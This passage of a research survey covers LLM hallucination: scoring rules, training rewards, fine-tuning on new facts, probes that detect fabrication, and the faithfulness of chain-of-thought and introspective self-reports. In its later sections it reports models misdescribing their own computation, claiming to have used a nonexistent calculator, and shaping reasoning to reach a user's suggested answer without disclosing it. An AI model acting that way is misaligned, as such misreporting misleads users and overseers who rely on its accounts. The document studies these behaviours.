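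Another experiment shows how accuracy scores can keep developers from adopting an effective remedy. Each of four models answered the 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice and abstained when it judged its two answers inconsistent. The table gives the results with and without this check.

| Model | Right answers | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 43 → 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 5 → 28 |
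| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 2 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 7 → 14 |

A developer who looks only at the first column would drop the check. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, it picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining. Even with the rule stated, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining from every question.

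Tests affect models indirectly. Developers use test scores to choose between versions of a model, and they often use a similar scoring rule as the reward in reinforcement learning. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives an example of such a reward. When developers train a model on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, wrong guesses and honest abstentions both receive no reward.

### Have the tests changed?

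In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate answers from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a fair answer that may contain hallucinations gets 5 or 6, and an answer that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, so "I don't know" could well score lower than a fabricated answer.

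Since then, tests that deduct points for errors, such as the AA-Omniscience index, have become more common, and Anthropic has reported a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. But *The Missing "I Don't Know"* found in September 2026 that four benchmarks, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, still give no credit for abstaining. All four date from 2021 or earlier and are too easy for the best current models, so they don't have much influence on which version of a model a leading developer releases. Still, Kalai and colleagues had asked for changes to the main tests because they expected separate hallucination tests to have little influence, and so far the changes have mostly been new tests.

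Developers can also resist this incentive, even though accuracy scores make models that abstain look worse. GPT-5-mini abstained on more than half of the questions when hardly any major benchmark rewarded abstention, and Gemini 4 Argon's low hallucination rate shows that a developer can go much further.

### Penalties as training rewards

Penalties that improve a test can fail as rewards in training. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model trained with them may stop answering altogether, even when it knows the answer.

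In their analysis, the model answers a question with probability σ, and training adjusts a number v that determines σ. If answering earns m points on average, a small change in v changes the expected score by

σ × (1 − σ) × m

The factor σ(1 − σ) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but only about 0.01 when it answers once in a hundred times, at which point training hardly changes the model. Developers usually add a KL penalty to the reward to keep the model close to its original behaviour, but Che and colleagues prove that the penalty's effect on v shrinks by the same factor. Once the model abstains from almost everything, neither the reward nor the penalty can get it answering again within a reasonable time.

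Training can make a model stop answering questions it could solve if answering every question would lose points overall and the decision to answer depends on parameters that all questions share. Training then lowers the model's general tendency to answer, including on questions where an answer would have earned points. Within ten training updates in one experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions that it could demonstrably still solve.

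A common training method also distorts the penalty. It compares several attempts at the same question and rescales their rewards. If the model answers in only one attempt and abstains in the others, rescaling removes the effect of the penalty's size, and the model learns as if the penalty for every error were one point. A penalty of 4.5 points should make the model answer only when it is more than 82 percent confident, but in this case it trains the model to answer above 50 percent.

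Che and colleagues recommend that the model always answer during training and report its confidence c. It then earns 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This rule rewards honest reports. A model that is right 60 percent of the time earns 0.76 on average if it reports 0.6, but only 0.67 if it reports 0.9. After training, the developer applies a confidence threshold and withholds answers below it. In their experiments this improved coverage, accuracy and calibration together. The proofs concern simplified models, and Che and colleagues note that an ordinary language model, which uses the same parameters for answers and refusals, falls outside one of the main theorems. Their objection applies to penalties as a training reward and does not weaken the case for penalties in tests.

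### Teaching a model new facts

Another cause is the example answers that developers use in post-training. People or other models write these answers, which may contain facts that the model never learned in pretraining. Researchers had long suspected that such examples teach a model to assert things it doesn't know.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this with PaLM 2-S, a Google model. To find out which facts the model knew, they asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples and collected 17 answers for each set. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right. They then trained copies of the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the copies on other questions.

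The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. While it had learned only a few of them, they did little harm. As it learned more, it increasingly gave wrong answers to questions about facts it had known before. A simple formula described the results well:

test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × k − 8.3 × u

where k and u are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, as shares of the whole training set. If half the examples are of each kind, the formula gives 40.6 percent at the point where the model has learned only the known half, and 36.4 percent once it has learned everything. Stopping early avoids most of the damage, and so does removing the unknown facts. In the most extreme case, the researchers trained the model on unknown facts alone until it had learned them all. Among the facts that it had always got right before, its accuracy was then only 55.8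 percent, compared with 95.6 percent if they stopped early.

More recent work suggests that the original suspicion was mostly wrong about the mechanism. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) compares several explanations. When a model learned that "Bergadena", an invented name that sounds like a city, is in Greece, it began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When it learned the same about "Loc_fcfb42", it did not make these mistakes, even after learning many such facts. If the model were learning to assert things it doesn't know, both names should have had the same effect. The paper concludes that the main cause is interference, which grows with the overlap between new facts and stored ones. In an earlier study cited in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), newly learned answers became more probable even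 in unrelated contexts, which also suggests interference.

This affects how we classify the resulting errors. A model that puts Milan in Greece because it has just learned about Bergadena may be recalling a stored answer for the wrong city rather than inventing one.

### Rewarding only the final answer

Much of today's post-training is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes out its reasoning, a program checks the final answer, and nobody checks the steps in between. This has worked very well for mathematics and programming.

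A side effect of reinforcement finetuning is that models become less likely to decline unanswerable questions. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) found that the standard method could cut the rate at which they decline by more than 80 percent. When unanswerable mathematics problems made up 10 percent of the training data, the models largely regained the ability to decline, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. This improvement carried over to factual questions.

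A second side effect is that training can reinforce false statements in the reasoning. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, give the example of a model that answers a question with "Mount Everest" after its reasoning places the mountain in Arizona and then retracts this. The final answer is right, so the whole text earns a reward, and training makes every part of it more probable, including the sentence about Arizona.

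To measure the effect, they trained six open models from the Qwen and OLMo families, the largest with 30 billion parameters, on 3,609 questions from each of two sets. TriviaQA covers general knowledge. QuALITY asks about particular stories and articles, which the researchers first taught to the models. From attempts with a correct final answer, GPT-4.1-mini extracted statements that were false according to the story or to web sources. It turned each one into a multiple-choice question in which the false statement was the "right" option and three other plausible but wrong answers were the alternatives. The memorization score of a false statement h is then

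m(h) = average recall of h after the model was rewarded for it − recall of h just before

As a control, the researchers did the same with false statements the models had made about questions outside the training set, which never earned a reward.

| Question set | Rewarded false statements | Control |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | +5.66 points | +0.47 |
| TriviaQA | +4.01 points | −0.13 |
| Average | +4.83 points | +0.17 |

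The score for rewarded statements was positive for all six models on both sets. The models also became much more likely to write the false statements after the reward, with no comparable rise in the control group. The control matters because reinforcement learning tends to make models more confident in general, which could have raised recall of any false statement.

Retracting a false statement made practically no difference. On TriviaQA, the scores for retracted and unretracted statements differed by at most 0.18 points in any model. Trying an idea and then dropping it is useful in mathematics, because the dropped idea does no harm to the final answer, but in factual questions it gives the model practice in writing falsehoods.

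The effect was stronger for difficult questions. Atmakuru and Goyal suspect that this comes from the training method, which gives each attempt a weight:

weight = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a question. If seven are right, each of them gets a weight of about 0.38. If only one is right, it gets 2.65, seven times as much. Any false statements in its reasoning get the same weight. This is desirable for a hard mathematics problem, because the one successful attempt may contain a new method, but a hard factual question has no method to discover.

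The models also became less likely to reject the false statements. When "None of the above" replaced one of the wrong alternatives, the models chose it 7.23 percentage points less often after training with the reward than before. A second round of training did not remove what they had learned in the first. A KL penalty lowered the memorization score on QuALITY by only 0.52 points on average.

An increase of about five points on a multiple-choice test is modest, and a model that picks a false option from a list won't necessarily produce it in a free answer. But there are many such statements to learn from. They appeared in 27 to 55 percent of the sentences in the reasoning, depending on the model and the question set. Checking each sentence is the obvious remedy, but it takes a lot of resources. It could also discourage the trial and error that makes written reasoning useful, because a checker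 would have to decide whether a retracted falsehood counts as an error.

The study also shows how a fabrication can become fact recall. The first time a model places Mount Everest in Arizona, it is fabricating. If training then stores the claim in the model's parameters, repeating it later is fact recall, even though the claim is still false and no human-written document contains it.

### Is fabrication inevitable?

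Some researchers argue that language models will always hallucinate to some extent. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), for example, holds that fundamental limits and flawed data guarantee a baseline rate of hallucination, which bad incentives increase. Kalai and colleagues reject this conclusion for anything but base models. They argue that one could easily build a program that never hallucinates. It would contain a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and reply "I don't know" to everything else.

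The classification bound still holds for such a system, but it no longer implies any errors. In the example with 100 people, suppose the model says "I don't know" instead of guessing the 50 birthdays it hasn't learned. It now gives a total probability of 1 to statements above the threshold, while those statements make up only half of the training distribution. So δ is 0.5, which cancels the 50 percent that came from the classification errors. The model avoids errors by no longer imitating its training data. Limits on computation don't make errors unavoidable either. No efficient program can decrypt a well-encrypted message without the key, but it can avoid a wrong answer by declining to give one.

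But giving up calibration does not by itself prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examine the setting of an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, in which true statements are a tiny fraction of all possible ones and every statement outside the training data is equally likely to be true. If there are at most K facts and |U| unseen statements, the probability that a new statement is true is at most K/|U|. A model that produces new statements will therefore almost certainly produce false ones, whether or not it is calibrated, and more training data alone won't prevent this. A model that only repeats what it has seen avoids hallucination in this setting.

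This result depends heavily on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for birthdays but not for sums, because a model that has learned to add can correctly answer a sum it has never seen. The setting also defines a fact as a statement that the source of the training data could produce, so a model trained on Wikipedia would be "hallucinating" if it stated a truth that is not in Wikipedia. The theorem therefore describes the risk of making up arbitrary facts and has little bearing on computation.

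Abstaining avoids errors because "I don't know" makes no claim about the world, but it also makes a model less useful. A perfectly calibrated model that answers only when it is at least 90 percent confident can still be wrong in up to a tenth of its answers. To avoid errors entirely, it would have to withhold every answer it has any doubt about, including those with 90 percent confidence, most of which would have been right.

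For this reason, as *I-CALM* (2026) points out, a low error rate alone does not show that a model abstains well. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions, get 54 right and abstain from the other 40. If both must then guess on those 40, the first model gets 4 right and the second gets 30. Both had the same error rate before guessing, but the second withheld 30 correct answers. *I-CALM* uses such forced guesses to measure how many correct answers a model withholds. By this measure, GPT-5-mini's abstentions on SimpleQA look well chosen, since only about one in eleven of its forced guesses was right.

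To abstain well, a model must distinguish the questions it can answer correctly from those it can't, and Lindsey and colleagues have found a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that withholds answers about unfamiliar names. A model doesn't necessarily get better at this as it learns more. Kalai and colleagues point out that a small model that has learned no Māori can decline every question in that language, whereas a model that has learned some has to judge its confidence each time. A search engine reduces the number of questions a model can't answer, but some birthdays are not on the web. When a search for one of them finds nothing, the model must again either guess or abstain, and guessing still scores better on a test that counts only right answers.

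## Does fabrication look different from recall inside the model?

Hicks, Humphries and Slater hold that the same process generates a chatbot's true and false statements. This is right in the sense that a model has no separate program for making things up. Recalled and invented answers could still differ inside the network, and researchers can test whether they do by recording and altering hidden states while a model answers. The results mostly indicate that they do differ, but also show why some false answers are so hard to tell from true ones.

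### A circuit that withholds answers

When Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku continue the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball", the kind of guess that pretraining encourages. When they asked the same question in chat format, the model apologised and replied that it could not find a record of such a sports figure.

The researchers traced this reply to a group of "can't answer" features. Features active in any exchange between a user and the assistant switch this group on, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppress both groups, and the model answers "Basketball".

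To check this account, the researchers changed the activity of the "known answer" and "known entity" features in four prompts:

| Question | Usual reply | Change to the features | New reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Declines | Activated | A seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Suppressed | Sometimes a word like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
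| A paper by Josh Batson | Declines | Activated | A hallucinated answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | A paper that he did not write | Strongly suppressed | Declines |

The model credited Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real and famous paper that he did not co-write. Several of the "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. The model apparently recognised the name, which suppressed the default reply, and then produced a plausible title. Josh Batson, who worked on the study, is less famous, so the model gave the default reply.

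The circuit therefore seems to respond to how familiar a name is, which only roughly indicates whether the model has stored the particular fact. This could explain why the models that Fan and colleagues tested abstained more often on invented artworks and papers than on real but obscure ones.

Activating the features for unfamiliar names, however, did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. The successful interventions also required large changes relative to the features' normal activity, so Lindsey and colleagues think they have found only part of the mechanism. The circuit affects whether the model answers, but recall and guessing might still look the same inside the model once it starts answering.

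### Two kinds of wrong answer

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) compared fabrication and recall directly in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* They had two base models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, complete 12,293 sentences about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. They avoided facts such as citizenship, which a model can often guess from a name.

For each wrong answer, they blocked attention from the person's name to the later positions in the prompt and measured how much the probabilities for the next token changed. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

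JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P ÷ M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q ÷ M), with M = (P + Q) ÷ 2

P is the set of probabilities before the blocking, and Q is the set after it. The result is zero if the name makes no difference. Cheang and colleagues call an error "associated" if its value is above the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Llama 3 gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

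They illustrate an associated error with "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago". Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training texts, and the model wrongly uses this association to give his birthplace. (Their example of a correct answer, that Obama studied in Chicago, is a similar mistake, as he taught law there but studied elsewhere.) For an unassociated error, they imagine a model that has no information about a Brenda Johnston and gives her birthplace as Portland.

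Associated errors occur mainly with famous people. For the people with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94 percent of Llama 3's answers were unassociated errors and only 1 percent were associated ones. For those with the most views, the figures were 34 and 14 percent. Users probably ask about famous people more often, so associated errors could be a larger share of the mistakes they see than of the mistakes in the study.

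Associated errors closely resemble correct answers inside the network. In both cases, the model follows the three steps of fact recall that Geva and colleagues described, and a lot of information flows from the name to the last position. At layer 25, the average cosine similarity between hidden states at that position was about 0.2 within the group of correct answers, about 0.2 within associated errors and about 0.5 within unassociated errors (1 would mean that they all point in the same direction). The hidden states for unassociated errors are more alike because they receive little information from the name and mostly reflect the wording that the prompts share.

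This result follows partly from the researchers' use of attention to the name to sort the errors. But they also corrupted the hidden states at the name and at the last position, which they had not used for sorting. This also affected correct answers and associated errors similarly, and unassociated errors much less.

They then trained probes to separate correct answers from each kind of error, with 1,000 training examples and 200 test examples of each. The scores are AUROC values, which give the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen correct answer. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

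| Signal (Llama 3 8B) | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hidden state at the last position | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

For Mistral, the probe at the last position scored 0.92 and 0.63.

Training the models to decline gave a similar result. After being trained to decline 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors, Llama 3 declined 82 percent of new questions of this kind, 28 percent of questions that had led to associated errors, and 29.5 percent of those it had previously answered correctly. The training therefore did not separate associated errors from facts. When trained on associated errors instead, the model declined only 33 percent of new questions of that kind.

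Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something, rather than whether the result is true. If the probes had detected truth, they should have worked about equally well on both kinds of error. In this report's terms, unassociated errors are fabrications, and they do look different from recall. Associated errors are closer to faulty recall, so it makes sense that they look like recall. The line between the two is not sharp, however. Claude's answer about Karpathy drew on his real association with deep learning but invented the authorship.

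The conclusion is a little too strong in other ways. A score of 0.69 is poor but above chance, so the hidden states contain some information about truth. The threshold is an average, so some correct answers must fall below it too. The study also covers only two small models and four kinds of fact, all in short completions.

### Flagging invented names as they appear

Other researchers report much better detection in longer texts. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model is still writing. They had several models write long answers full of details, and Claude 4 Sonnet checked each detail with a web search. The probe then learned to calculate, for every token i,

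pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

where hᵢ is the hidden state in a late layer, w and b are the learned weights, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The highest value within a name or date is its score, because often only one token is wrong, such as the last digits of a year.

On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, this probe had an AUROC of 0.87. Training small additions to the model's layers along with the probe raised this to 0.90, compared with 0.71 for a method that samples several answers and compares their meanings. This version did equally well on medical questions, which were not in its training data. It also had an AUROC of 0.875 at spotting wrong solutions to mathematics problems, although the researchers had trained it only to detect invented details.

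These scores don't contradict those of Cheang and colleagues, because Obeso and colleagues did not separate the two kinds of error. If a detector scores A on one kind and B on the other, its score on a mixture is the weighted average:

AUROC = share of the first kind × A + share of the second kind × B

In Llama 3's answers about people, 84 percent of the errors were unassociated. A detector that scored 0.93 on these and 0.69 on associated errors would score 0.89 overall, which would hide its weakness on the associated ones.

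A probe with an AUROC of 0.90 still makes many mistakes. With a threshold that wrongly flags 10 percent of genuine details, it catches 72 percent of the invented ones. In an answer with 400 genuine details and 100 invented ones, it would flag 40 of the genuine details and 72 of the invented ones. Obeso and colleagues also used probes to make a model abstain on short factual questions, and found that meaningfully reducing hallucinations also eliminated about half of the correct answers. They consider the method not yet reliable enough for practical use.

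Some of the apparent errors may come from the labels. When the researchers planted 904 errors in Wikipedia passages, their automatic checker found 80.6 percent of them and wrongly flagged 15.8 percent of the unchanged details. The approach is also less suited to false connections between real things. A false link between Karpathy and the ImageNet paper, for example, contains no invented name to flag.

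### Distance to a stored memory

A measure from May 2026 seems at first to solve the problem. Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026), in *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, propose that each stored fact has its own region in the space of hidden states, and that different wordings of a question all lead the model there. For a fact that the model never learned, there is no such region. They therefore average the hidden states for several wordings of a stored fact i to get a centre mᵢ, and measure how far a new hidden state h is from the nearest centre:

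δ = minᵢ ‖h − mᵢ‖

The researchers taught Qwen2.5-3B five-digit codes for 1,600 invented identifiers and then asked it about identifiers it had never seen. This was a clean test of fabrication because they knew exactly what the model had learned. The base model had declined such questions, but after the training it made up codes. Distance separated recalled codes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.993. The spread of the output probabilities had an AUROC of 0.968, but the model gave about 13 percent of the invented codes with almost complete certainty, so no threshold on that measure could flag every invented code without rejecting nearly all the correct ones.

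They then asked the model, without this extra training, 196 real questions about capitals, official languages and continents. It answered 149 correctly, and distance separated these perfectly from the 47 errors, with an AUROC of 1.000. But they had built the centres from those same 149 correct answers, so each correct answer had a centre close by and the wrong ones did not. The perfect score may partly result from this design. A useful control would be to build centres for 149 randomly chosen questions and see whether those questions also end up closer to a centre than the rest.

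Distances to the centres for capitals were of little use for telling right answers from wrong ones on other questions. The AUROC was 0.528 for continents and 0.171 for languages. Wrong answers about languages were usually closer to a centre than right ones. A small network that learned to estimate the distance from questions about capitals did better, with an AUROC of 0.887 on languages and continents together.

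Liang and colleagues accept that the measure has a limit in principle, because a common misconception can have a region of its own, and a model that repeats it will be close to a stored memory. This agrees with what Cheang and colleagues found by a different method, which is that a false statement the model has stored looks like recall because the model is in fact recalling it.

### What do the detectors respond to?

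Many other studies report high scores, but some of the tests are easier than they look. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on six data sets and added a control that compares only the wording of correct and hallucinated answers. On the widely used HaluEval data set, this control scored 0.98 without any access to a model. Four of the six data sets supply the answers in the prompt, so a detector can pick up differences in wording unrelated to how a model produces an answer. DRIFT, the paper's own probe, scored 0.96 on HaluEval but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers.

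The results were better on HaluBench, which the paper classes as freely generated text. DRIFT and SAPLMA, a simple probe from 2023, both scored 0.91 with Llama 3.3 70B. The wording control scored 0.77 there, so the text may partly explain even these scores. On RAGTruth, where models answer from supplied documents, the paper describes every method as close to chance, although one scored 0.78 in its results.

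These findings cast doubt on some of the strongest claims. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports scores of 0.904 to 1.000 for simple probes on four data sets, including HaluEval and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's wording control scored 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) gave three models true and false texts written in advance, and their probe distinguished the two with a score of 0.952. Most of the signal lay along a single direction, the difference between the average hidden states for false and true texts. When they removed this direction, the score fell to 0.499. Text length alone scored at most 0.61, so the probe did not rely only on length. But the directions for different data sets were roughly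 at right angles, and Lee and colleagues limit their conclusions to texts supplied to the models.

The best evidence that hidden states represent truth comes from tests on a wider range of statements supplied to the model. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth, from definitions ("A triangle has three sides") to facts about fictional worlds. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others but failed, scoring about 0.55, when the model had changed its own answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. A probe trained on all the data handled these cases too, so the hidden states did contain a signal that the narrower probes had missed.

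Recognising a false statement is a different task from detecting one's own error, though. A model that has stored the fact that a triangle has three sides can detect a conflict when it reads that a triangle has four. But if it has stored only a strong link between Obama and Chicago, it may have no conflict to detect. The results of Ying and colleagues are therefore compatible with those of Cheang and colleagues.

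A signal that a probe can detect may not affect the model's answer. Ying and colleagues shifted hidden states along the direction that worked for all kinds of truth, and the model performed slightly worse. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), probes detected hallucinations, but altering the model's hidden states did not correct them.

Probes may also use different information for different questions. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) blocked attention from the key words of a question and checked whether a probe's prediction of the answer's correctness changed. The prediction depended on the question for some answers, mostly correct ones about well-known subjects, but for others, mostly about obscure subjects, it stayed the same even when the researchers removed the question. Unless the answer repeats the question's content, a prediction that doesn't depend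 on the question can't come from checking the fact, because "Columbia" is right for the capital of South Carolina and wrong for the capital of Ohio. It may reflect the kind of answer a model writes when it is guessing. Treating the two cases separately raised the probing score for Llama 3 8B from 0.89 to 0.94 on PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying popularity, and from 0.70 to 0.79 on questions people had typed into Google.

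### New data and other models

A detector is useful only if it works on questions unlike those in its training data. *TriLens* (2026) does comparatively well on such questions. It converts the hidden states at each layer into word probabilities and measures how spread out those probabilities are. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) uses small sets of neurons in Gemma 3 4B, and its results depend heavily on the data.

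| Detector | AUROC on its own data set | AUROC on other data sets |
|---|---|---|
| *TriLens* | 0.907 (average) | 0.848 (average) |
| SAPLMA, as tested in *TriLens* | 0.778 (average) | 0.678 (average) |
| DRIFT, trained on HaluBench | 0.804 | 0.481 to 0.595 |
| Gemma neurons, trained on biomedical questions | 0.969 | 0.626 and 0.646 |
| Distance to stored capitals | 1.000 | 0.171 to 0.528 |

The figures come from different models and data sets, so they can't be used to rank the detectors. TriLens was also tested on HaluEval, where the wording alone can reveal the answer. A detector's score on its own data is a poor guide to its score on other data. For example, the Gemma probe with the lowest score on its own data, 0.702, scored 0.809 on the biomedical questions.

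According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes for truth generalise much worse once a task requires even a few more steps of computation. This is not true of every probe, as Obeso and colleagues' good result on mathematics problems shows, but a detector that works for recalled facts may well fail for calculated ones.

Two studies of whether detectors transfer between models got different results, but they tested different kinds of transfer. *CHORD* (2026) took three detectors that did well on the model they were trained for and applied them to the hidden states of another model of similar size, where their performance fell almost to chance. Two networks can encode the same information in unrelated ways, so a probe trained on one may not work on the other's hidden states. Obeso and colleagues had each probe's own model read another model's answers, so the probe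 still received hidden states from the model it was trained on. The probes worked nearly as well on these answers as on their own model's, and the difference was typically 0.02 to 0.04.

*Grounding Probes* (2026) deliberately uses this second arrangement, detecting unsupported claims with a separate "observer" model. Its scores are lowest on summaries, at 0.770 to 0.838, but these are still far better than the near-chance results Hussain and Kantarcioglu report for answers based on documents.

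An observer model receives only the finished text, so a probe on its hidden states must rely on the wording or on what the observer itself has stored, not on how the text was produced. In Obeso and colleagues' tests, probes on larger models were better at judging every model's text. This would be expected if the probes work partly by checking facts, although the probes on larger models also had more trainable parameters. High detection scores are therefore weaker evidence about the process of fabrication than experiments that intervene in the model while it answers. Comparing an observer with the model that wrote the text would show how much the writer's own hidden states add, but *Grounding Probes* does not report that comparison. The small differences in Obeso and colleagues' results suggest that the writer's hidden states may not add much for invented names and dates.

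## Do models say truthfully how they got an answer?

Probes and interventions require access to the network, but any user can ask a model how it got an answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. When the researchers traced the computation in this conversation, they found the same two parallel paths as before instead of the procedure the model had described.

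The researchers suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. Training shaped its parameters in whatever way produced correct sums, but it learned to explain sums by imitating its training texts, where people describe the method taught in school. Its answer accurately describes how people add, but is a fabrication as a report of what the model itself had just done.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains why a model can misreport how it got an answer. The model writes its explanation in further passes through the network, with the finished answer in its context, and nothing guarantees that these passes use the information that produced the answer. Reading more transcripts can't show whether they do. If an explanation leaves out a known cause, the model may have ignored that cause while writing the explanation, or used it without mentioning it.

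*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that people, too, can often explain their decisions without having access to the processes behind them. A person may accurately list what they considered and still be wrong about why they decided as they did. Some of these reports, from people or models, may still be useful, but each kind needs its own test.

### Reasoning written before the answer

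Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can affect that answer, unlike an explanation written afterward. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced one faithful and two unfaithful cases in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

In the faithful case, the model needed the square root of 0.64, and the trace confirmed that it computed the square root of 64. In the other two, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly. In one, it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The trace contained no sign of a calculation, so the model was probably guessing, but the method may have missed something. Lindsey and colleagues call this bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense.

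In the last case, the user added that they had worked out the whole problem by hand and got 4. The model's next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the cosine had to be 0.8 to reach 4. The true value is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians and 0.92 if it is in degrees. Features for "4" and for dividing by 5 produced 0.8, and the model presented this as the cosine. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model moved away from 0.8.

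They also changed the number that the user suggested. The model's reasoning about the cosine always arrived at the new number, but its answer for the square root of 64 remained 8. This test doesn't require access to the network's internals, and others have used it on a larger scale. Experimenters add a hint to a question, and if removing the hint changes the answer, the hint must have mattered. They then check whether the written reasoning mentions it. Yanda Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint, and models disclosed the hint in well under 20 percent of cases, according to the summary in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026).

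Hints can also be implicit. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes experiments by Turpin and colleagues, who arranged multiple-choice examples so that the right option was always in the same position, such as B. Models then tended to choose B on the next question and wrote detailed justifications for it even when it was wrong. Models also make mistakes in their written steps and still reach the right answer, without mentioning a correction. Following these steps literally would give a different result, so the model must have done some of the computation outside them.

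According to work cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. On easier questions, the reasoning can be "performative", meaning that the model keeps writing steps long after it has settled on an answer.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) tested whether a model needs its written steps to add numbers. It used three versions of Olmo 3 7B, saved after successive stages of post-training, the last of which was reinforcement learning with checkable answers. While a model continued a partly written solution, Dalton blocked its attention to selected sentences and recorded how often the digit in the relevant column changed.

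Blocking only the sentence that uses a carry, such as "2 + 4 + 1 (carry)", changed the digit about as often as blocking a random sentence. When Dalton also blocked the sentence before it, which works out the carry, the disruption to the final version of the model was far greater, and significantly larger than for random pairs of sentences. The model can apparently recover a carry from the earlier sentence when it can't attend to the later one.

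The written carry in these solutions seems to be part of the computation, unlike the carry in Claude's explanation. However, blocking both sentences also disturbed other digits, so the missing carry can't explain the whole effect, and the result for the earliest version was inconclusive. Still, the two earlier versions got more answers right when Dalton gave them reasoning written by the final version, so the content of that reasoning was useful, not just its length.

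### Can models report what happens inside them?

To test self-reports directly, researchers change something inside a model and then ask about it, because they then know the right answer. They usually add a vector to the hidden state:

h ← h + α × r × v

Here v is a direction that may represent a concept, r is the typical size of the hidden states at that layer, and α is the strength of the change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic injected concepts into Claude models this way. Transformer's *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'* reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection in about 20 percent of trials, although nobody had trained them to do so. There were no false alarms in 100 control trials.

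*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a model's report about its internal state as introspection only if the report is correct, depends on that state, and was not inferred from the model's own earlier output. A model that describes itself as a language model is correct, for example, but it may only be repeating what it learned in training. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) applies the same criteria and finds a causal link between internal changes and what models report about them.

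Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that such reports are specifically about the model's internal states. They added a condition in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. In this condition, four models with downloadable parameters often reported that someone had tampered with their hidden states, even though the instructions explained the difference between the two kinds of influence. The models may therefore detect something unusual without identifying its source.

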